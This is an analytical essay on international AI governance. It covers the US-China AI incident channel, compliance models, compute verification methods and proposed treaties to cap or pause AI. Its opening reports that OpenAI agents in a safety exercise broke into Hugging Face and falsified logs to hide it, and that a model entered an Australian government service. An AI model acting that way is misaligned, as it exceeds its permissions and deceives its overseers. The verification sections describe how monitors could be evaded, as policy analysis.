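Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA "emerged from the shadows of Hiroshima and Nagasaki". The protocol on blinding lasers is a modest counterexample. Events in the summer of 2026 might have counted as a crisis for AI.

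In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to the account OpenAI published in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then, Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

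Two international responses followed. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council, though the briefing created no obligations. The Council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, also with a speaker from Anthropic, and Dwan thinks it has followed the UN's other debates on AI rather than led them. President Xi made a state visit to Washington the same week, and he and President Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

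The incidents probably explain the channel's purpose better than they explain why the two governments made a deal at all. Relations had been improving since a summit in Beijing in May, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed AI at trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's visit in September. China's commerce ministry called that discussion the first such dialogue under the trade arrangement. The Biden administration had held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

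Chernobyl shows that a stronger shock can produce a treaty quickly. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted the accident two days later, after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others when radiation from an accident may reach them. It took effect that October, faster than any of the weapons agreements. The IAEA had published guidelines on what to report in 1985, so diplomats had something to work from.

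Nobody is known to have died in the incidents of 2026, and no agency had a draft ready.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the short September agreement on AI seventh of eight. The two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet next in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House described the same arrangement but called the technology "super intelligence"; Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

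He also limited what the talks could cover. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", that it leads China by at least a year, and that he does not want to open up its technology.

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) raised this the day after the announcement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and also asked what each side would have to tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA, the American state broadcaster, proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such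 as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The choice of threshold would have determined whether the summer's incidents counted. The Hugging Face break-in qualifies under Triolo's trigger, because the agents entered an American company's systems, but probably not under Chan's. The Australian case might fall outside both, since it happened in a third country, and Australia is not part of the channel.

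A government can share information only about incidents it knows of. Triolo says that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold. In the Hugging Face case, the developer did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible. A duty to report would therefore have to begin when a company suspects an incident, and companies would also have to monitor for incidents.

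Triolo wants dedicated technical staff to answer alerts, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks and thinks that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, nobody had said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

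The Cold War hotline shows what a finished arrangement looks like. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments specified the equipment and cable route in a written memorandum. In 1971 they added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. That duty came eight years after the hotline, so the details still missing after a few weeks are not strong evidence of failure, although the Americans and Soviets at least agreed on what a nuclear explosion was.

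### What the November meeting added

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the plans did not mention such an exchange.

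Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, and NDTV noted that Washington had yet to publish one. Bessent afterwards described an understanding about humans in military decisions. Neither side's reported statements mentioned a threshold, a staff, a duty to report, or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News that both leaders want regulations on AI, two months after he had ruled out putting brakes on AI.

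Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that these companies had been renting computing power in Southeast Asia to train their models, and that Beijing called the restriction economic coercion. According to Mint, officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. So Bessent's Treasury is both running the safety dialogue and tightening the controls that China most resents. The Straits Times reported that he told CNBC American laboratories must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

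This arrangement makes the dialogue vulnerable, because either side could suspend it in protest over tariffs or chips. But the new chip rule did not stop the presidents from meeting or Xi from asking for more coordination on AI, which suggests that both governments want to keep AI separate from those disputes, at least for now.

### An early regime or a substitute for one

| Step | United States | China | Binding | Phase |
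|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | yes | yes | no | agenda formation |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | yes | no | no | negotiation, begun and dropped |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | signed | no | once ratified | terms agreed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | no | yes | no | agenda formation |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | opposed the panel's membership | yes | no | agenda formation |
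| Delhi declaration, 2026 | yes | yes | no | agenda formation |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | yes | yes | no | agreed in outline |

A regime may still be forming. Levy and colleagues found that agenda formation and negotiation often take two decades or more, and governments have been working on frontier AI for only three years. Of Krasner's four parts of a regime, the principle already exists, since both critical states accepted at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A norm that AI should stay under human control may be emerging, as both governments now say that it should. The American administration rejects global governance but has agreed to talk to its main rival about accidents. Sisson thinks that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Maas sees an advantage in several overlapping institutions, because governments can experiment in one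 and copy what works into another.

On the other reading, governments have found that they can satisfy public concern by holding meetings. The summits and UN bodies do not bind companies, no rule restricts what a company may build or release, and the one attempt to define severe risks lapsed without comment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA reports that he also said China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Chesterman doubts Maas's optimism about fragmentation and points out that a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it.

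The second reading describes the present better. For Levy and colleagues, one sign of a regime is that parties harmed by a violation appeal to its rules. When an OpenAI agent entered a government system in Australia, Australia could complain to the company or turn to ordinary law on computer intrusion, but it had no international rule on AI to invoke. The first reading could still prove right about the future, and the incident channel is the most likely place to find out. To adopt a written threshold and a domestic duty to report, both governments would have to impose requirements on their own companies, which no summit declaration has made them do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

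## Detecting a breach and keeping states in compliance

No court or police force could make the United States or China keep an agreement on AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity. A government that breaks an agreement can expect the others to start building the weapon too. Whether that prospect deters it depends largely on how much it could gain before the others noticed.

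### When a rule enforces itself

Game theorists model this problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments have agreed not to build a certain kind of AI system, and each decides every month whether to comply. A government gets R a month while both comply, and T a month while it cheats unnoticed. Once the other government notices, the agreement ends for good and each gets P a month. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. Each government values a payoff one month away at d times the same payoff today, where d is slightly below 1.

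If detection takes k months, the cheater gets T for k months and P from then on. The discounted totals are:

- complying: R/(1 − d)
- cheating: [T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ]/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. With d = 0.95, the left-hand side falls to 0.5 after 13.5 months, so a government complies if it expects the other to catch it sooner than that. If T is 9, the limit falls to 5.6 months. These payoffs are invented, but they show that a more tempting technology needs faster detection. More patient governments comply even when detection is much slower. At d = 0.95, a benefit one year away counts for only 54% of its value. Raising d to 0.99, with T = 5, extends the limit from 13.5 months to 69.

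Inspectors can rarely promise to find a cheater by a certain date. If they instead have a chance q of catching it each month, complying pays when

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/[d(R − P)].

That is 5.3% a month for T = 5 and 15.8% for T = 9, so inspection can be far from perfect and still deter violations. False alarms also matter, because in this model a mistaken accusation ends the agreement just as a correct one does.

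### Why breakout is the disputed point

All of this assumes that the cheater falls back to P after detection. If it instead keeps a lasting advantage worth B a month, B replaces P in the first condition and the time allowed for detection shrinks (here with R = 3 and d = 0.95).

| Cheater's payoff after detection (B) | Months allowed, T = 5 | Months allowed, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 13.5 | 5.6 |
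| 2 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 or more | none | none |

When B is at least as large as R, the cheater does better than a complier before detection and no worse afterwards. Caring more about the future then doesn't deter a government from cheating, because it faces no later penalty. Inspectors are useful only if they catch the cheater while others can still stop it from finishing. The IAEA, for example, aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, because a state might need only weeks to make a bomb from it.

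People who expect AI to give a lasting advantage argue that a system able to do AI research would help build its successor, so a lead of a few months would grow. A government with much better AI might also find ways to disable its rivals' weapons. Others argue that leads in AI have been short. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and rivals can steal or rediscover what they lack, so B would soon fall back towards P. The record of short leads is evidence for the second view, but it comes from a period when people still did most AI research, which the first group expects to change.

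*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) questions whether states would gain from cheating. It argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. In terms of the model, a government that expected to lose control of the system it built would value cheating (T) less than mutual compliance (R), so it would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. Fear of losing control could therefore do more than any inspection to keep governments in compliance, but only those that have this fear.

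A government that isn't sure another state will comply would want measures that block violations as well as measures that reveal them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare the first kind to withholding tax from wages and the second to auditing accounts afterwards. Most of the measures researchers have designed for AI so far are closer to audits.

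### Counting and locating chips

Most current verification designs go back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that AI chips keep logs of their activity, that developers keep records of each large training run, and that governments track who owns the chips. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking whether declared data centres do only what their owners say and checking whether anyone has undeclared ones. A careful cheater will choose whichever type of violation inspectors are worse at detecting.

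Chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. It places a chip registry in the second category, "near-term", meaning that engineers could build it without fundamental research. Analysts can already search customs data for signs of smuggling.

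A new registry would not include chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards.

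A registry records who received a chip, but the chip may since have moved. To check its location, a trusted server can send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem more distant, but cannot make it seem closer. According to a study that Ansari cites, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. He considers the software version feasible in the near term. The method does not show what the chip is computing, and it cannot locate a chip that its owner keeps offline. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer from another place.

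### Finding hidden data centres

Data centres use a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, so analysts can look for the cooling equipment in satellite images. This works for large sites. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which is unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of the smaller ones.

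The table combines their description of three sizes of site with the speed Shavit gives for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of that speed.

| H100 chips | Power | What is visible outside | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled units like those on a hospital | under 10 months |
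| 100 | 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

A site with 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year while looking like any mid-sized commercial building. As training becomes more efficient, even smaller sites will be able to build a dangerous model. A cheater might also divide the work among several sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

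Electricity records help a little in detecting AI training. A steady load of 10 megawatts is obvious to the utility, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use power in the same way, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need the cooperation of utilities in the country they suspect. Ansari considers power monitoring deployable for rough detection, but notes that nobody has published its false-positive rate.

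Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. If a state actively conceals a site, they would not rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected. But their 10-megawatt detection limit is based on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

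### Checking what a chip has computed

Inspectors who have located a chip also need to know what it was used for. A chip in a training run holds part of the model's weights in its memory, so Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) save a copy of those weights at random moments and store a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes and can't be used to reconstruct it. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and refusing would in effect be an admission of guilt. Inspectors could then have parts of the run repeated to check whether the results match.

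The number of chips to inspect follows from simple probability. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 314 of them at full speed for a year, which is enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, so 95% of the guilty chips will have saved one within the last 30 days. A chip drawn at random is then incriminating with a probability of 0.00314 × 0.95, or 0.00298. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors must check n chips, where

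1 − (1 − 0.00298)ⁿ ≥ 0.9,

which gives about 771 a year. Spread evenly over the year, this is a 17% chance of detection each month, just above what the model required at T = 9.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of this size worldwide, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a stock of 10 million chips. With today's 20.2 million, the job would take about 470 inspectors if nothing else changed. Catching runs a tenth as large would take about ten times as many inspectors.

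The scheme still has gaps. Repeating a whole training run to check it would take as much computing as the original, and nobody has shown that a partial check would expose a well-made forgery. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell such work from training. Some chips would have to be exempt for now, and a cheater would use those. Ansari classes such training records as still needing research and development.

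**On-chip mechanisms.** These records are only as reliable as the chip that produces them. An H100 already has counters for its operations and accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. Designers have proposed adding a tamper-resistant meter that stops the chip after a set amount of computation, which would block a violation as well as reveal it. In principle, on-chip mechanisms give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's work. But Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that a state could probably defeat the protections on current chips.

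A rival government would also have to trust the chip's designer not to have added a back door. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He thinks engineers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than tamper-proof hardware, because nuclear inspectors also rely on seals that a person can break but not secretly repair.

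**External devices.** Inspectors could instead attach their own equipment to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster for later checks. Sensors that measure electric current are further developed. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that the classifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model families it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 88% against one unfamiliar disguise, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98%.

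Kimpson tried to detect hidden training without having to anticipate how it would be disguised. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to the work the operator had declared, which was answering queries and idling, so that anything else would raise an alarm. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the queries, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

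These are good results, but they come from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. Even one false alarm in 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips, although a single event is too little to establish the rate. The detector also depends on a recording that contains only the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training entirely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need complete control of the chip while making the recording.

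### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

A large AI project needs researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal a violation. Inspectors can interview them, and governments can protect and reward whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready, because they need no new technology and states have used them before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes them as likely to be critical if governments need verification soon. Unlike sensors, employees can also reveal undeclared sites and explain what a project is for.

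How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. According to MIRI's draft, states will sign a strict agreement only if many people fear AI, and some of those people will then report violations. That is plausible for a company in California but less so for a military project with hand-picked staff. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not reach Britain until 1989, 17 years after Moscow signed the convention. That is about three times the 69 months that even the more patient government in the example above would allow.

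Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission, including by intercepting communications. But a government often cannot publish its evidence without exposing its sources, so other governments have to take its word.

Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all six only 1.6% of the time. That calculation applies to declared data centres. An undeclared one would have no taps or sensors, and its owner would probably switch off the chips' own reporting. That leaves whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and the chance of escape rises to 12.5%. Even at declared sites, Baker and colleagues think cheaters could get round the technical layers until researchers make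 substantial progress.

### What inspection gives away

Even with better technology, a government may refuse inspections that would work. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main impediment to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to learn enough to assure the other side that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If reassuring one side takes more inspection than the other can safely allow, they reach no agreement, even when both would prefer one to an arms race. Their evidence includes the Cold War talks between the superpowers and the inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War. In 1999 the press revealed that American intelligence had used those inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

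In the major nuclear treaties, governments worked around the risk that inspections would expose secrets. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that the American-Soviet and American-Russian agreements of 1987, 1991 and 2010 concentrated on missiles and other delivery systems, which are relatively easy to observe. Checking the warheads themselves would have revealed how they were designed.

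An AI data centre has two kinds of secret. One is the weights and training methods, which inspectors might copy. The other is the location and number of the chips, which an enemy would need to know to bomb or sabotage them.

Privacy-preserving checks could protect the first kind. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors receive hashes rather than files, and any retraining takes place on a computer that both sides trust and that reports only whether the run followed the rules. Kimpson's probe measures current and never touches the model. The nuclear record is also encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts that governments feared industrial espionage by IAEA inspectors, yet the agency says it has had no substantiated case of a leak since 1970. (That is the agency's own account, and it had a reason to want a clean record.)

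This only partly resolves the trade-off. The shared computer needs chips that both governments trust, and Baker and colleagues say such clusters do not yet exist. Cryptography also cannot hide a building's size and location from inspectors, and a search for undeclared sites might lead them to military bases unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would reduce what a visit to a declared data centre reveals.

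Governments can also change what they will accept. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible. That may help explain why governments that have refused inspectors for decades sometimes admit them within a few years.

### When civilian and military uses look the same

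Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find that arms control is still possible, but that its prospects depend on how easily an observer can distinguish the military use from the civilian one and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. An intercontinental missile in its silo is hard to mistake for anything civilian, so inspectors can count missiles without learning much else. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart, and if the technology is widely used, closer access exposes more secrets. The trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is therefore worst when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses look alike.

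Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. An inspector who wanted to know whether a model was meant for weapons would therefore have to examine the code and data, which the developer most wants to protect. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. It is more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, which it says could work even with an imperfect balance between transparency and security.

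Negotiators can avoid part of the problem by choosing a rule that does not depend on purpose. If a treaty forbids every training run above a certain size, inspectors only have to establish how much computation took place, which they can do without reading the data. But the rule also stops large civilian runs, including some that might have led to new medicines, so companies and governments that want those benefits have a reason to oppose it. A rule against military models would permit the civilian runs, but it would require the kind of inspection that governments are least likely to allow.

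## Proposals to cap or halt AI development

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would limit AI development whatever its purpose, but they disagree about what to limit. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let developers train very large models only while auditors judge the risk acceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, would ban large training runs. The newest proposal, a "hardwired pause" from 2026, would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. Three of the researchers behind it, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised it in Mint.

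| | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | continuing with a model that fails its audit | training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some AI research | making chips that can train frontier models |
| Trigger | a compute threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | amount of computation, number of chips or research topic | the design of the chip |
| Who decides | national AI safety institutes | the United States and China, each with a veto | participating governments |
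| Check | audits of models and companies | on-site monitoring of all large chip clusters | control of chip production and a count of existing chips |
| Penalty | none specified | from sanctions to military strikes | collapse of the agreement |
| Change or end | the institutes revise the threshold | both powers must agree to changes; a party can leave after 12 months' notice | could last a decade or more |

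### A treaty that stops only the models that fail

Under the conditional treaty, AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, decide how to count compute towards it and revise it over time. The treaty would not ban any model in advance, but a developer that wanted to train a model above the threshold would have to open it to testers from an institute or another public body. The testers could examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers, and would test it at intervals during development. The timing matters because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

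If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. The institute could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. Nuclear regulators already work this way. In the United States, the goal for a new reactor is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet confidently calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one buys.

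Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes set the threshold. The other proposals they review start regulating at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). At the speed MIRI's team assumes, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day but would need 20 years to perform 10²⁵. The lowest threshold would cover many university laboratories, while the highest would cover only well-funded companies and states.

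The main objections to this treaty concern feasibility. The treaty depends on judgements that testers cannot yet make reliably. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examines a domestic scheme that also relies on risk assessments in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group concludes that a good version would be ideal, but that because such assessments are subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse or bungle the scheme.

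In an international version, institutes might also be judging their own country's companies. The most revealing tests require access to secrets, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed at home, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. The Chinese government, for example, would have to rely on an American institute to judge whether an American model was safe. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could inspect sites, which would help show whether a run had taken place but not whether the model was dangerous.

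The treaty also has no penalty for a government that ignores a finding. Scholefield and colleagues hope to attract members through trade and shared AI benefits. They accept that governments might not act until AI has done concrete harm, so they recommend that companies start reporting incidents now.

The treaty is easier to defend on desirability, since a developer with a safe model would lose only the time and money spent on audits. MIRI's team objects that the treaty permits too much. They argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and that regulators know no more than developers about how to make a superintelligent system safe.

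### What MIRI's draft would forbid

MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than some developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code for inspection, give supervised access to its data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

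Existing models get a separate limit, because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and many have public weights. People could still use these models but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The draft also allows exemptions for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

**Chip registration.** Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The owner could keep using the chips, but the government would register their type, number and location. It would also update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off. MIRI's team chose sixteen to match the training limits. At half their maximum speed, sixteen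 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, so someone who stayed below the registration limit could break the ban only very slowly.

**Restricted research.** Those two years would shrink if training methods kept improving. If efficiency tripled each year, then after about four years the same sixteen chips could do in a week what now takes them two years. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Officials would classify each restricted topic as monitored or banned, and nobody could fund, teach or publish research on banned topics. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal.

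To enforce limits on research, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's team admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but considers it necessary here. They estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to building frontier models, so governments could keep track of most of the people who matter. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The team also concedes that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

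The precedents for the research limits are not very encouraging. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether that is compatible with free speech. MIRI's team also cites the American export controls on encryption, which slowed law-abiding companies but did little to stop anyone else. The team acknowledges that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a rule, not that the rule will work. The research limits might likewise fail, and they would restrict ordinary scientific freedom even if they succeeded.

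### Who would enforce MIRI's draft

The draft gives nearly all the power to an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Both must agree to any decision, and each can veto the rulings of the technical body that runs the system. MIRI's team argues a small council can change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could act even faster by lowering a threshold for 30 days without asking the council.

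Other countries would have little say. They could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect for everyone once the council agreed to it, whereas an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Developing countries that already suspect that AI safety is another way to deny them access would have good reason to object, although the draft lets them keep monitored chips and allows the council to admit more members.

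Short-notice inspections have a similar weakness. Once the council approved one, the suspected state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. Each power could still use its own intelligence agencies to look for violations, and MIRI's team expects both to insist on doing so because they distrust each other.

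The draft also allows a party to act on its own evidence. If other measures had failed, or if there were no time for them, the party could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. It could do the same to projects in states outside the agreement. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. The threat of such action might deter a small country, but it is much less credible between two nuclear powers. A Chinese promise not to retaliate for an American strike on a data centre near Shanghai would be hard to believe, and so would an American promise not to retaliate for a Chinese strike on a data centre in the United States.

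A state could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face the same threat of force afterwards. MIRI's team says these exit terms go further than any it found in past treaties. A government leaving to build superintelligence would probably ignore them.

The agreement has no end date. Its conditions for lifting the limits might include several years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), consensus among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Since both powers must approve any change, either could keep the limits in place as long as both stayed in the agreement.

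### How a hardwired pause would work

The hardwired pause relies on the difference between training a model and running a finished one, which engineers call inference. Training repeatedly changes the model's weights. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every processor must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so a very large model needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips working as one machine. Inference leaves the weights unchanged. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that producing text takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory, and that ordinary AI chips use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity while doing it.

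A manufacturer could therefore make a chip that runs models well but is poor at training them, by giving it plenty of memory but little arithmetic capacity and slow connections to other chips. The Berkeley professors give a stricter example, a chip with the design and weights of one approved model built into its circuits. Nobody could use it to train a new frontier model, because the weights are part of the hardware.

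Chips with a single AI model built into the hardware are at an early stage. In early 2026, Turing Post reported that the start-up Taalas was demonstrating one. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by a Chinese research team, had proposed a similar design, mainly to save energy. The market for these chips is limited today because a better model soon replaces the one inside. A pause in training new frontier models would largely remove that problem and make the chips more attractive to buyers.

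To begin the pause, governments would halt production of training-capable chips while factories increased production of inference-only ones. Once there were enough inference-only chips, owners would retire the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Scientists might keep some in internationally supervised centres for declared research. Ageing would help remove the rest, since AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years. But a government could keep a reserve in storage, and the professors concede that the pause might not last without a thorough count of existing chips. Around a million may be untraceable, as the previous section noted.

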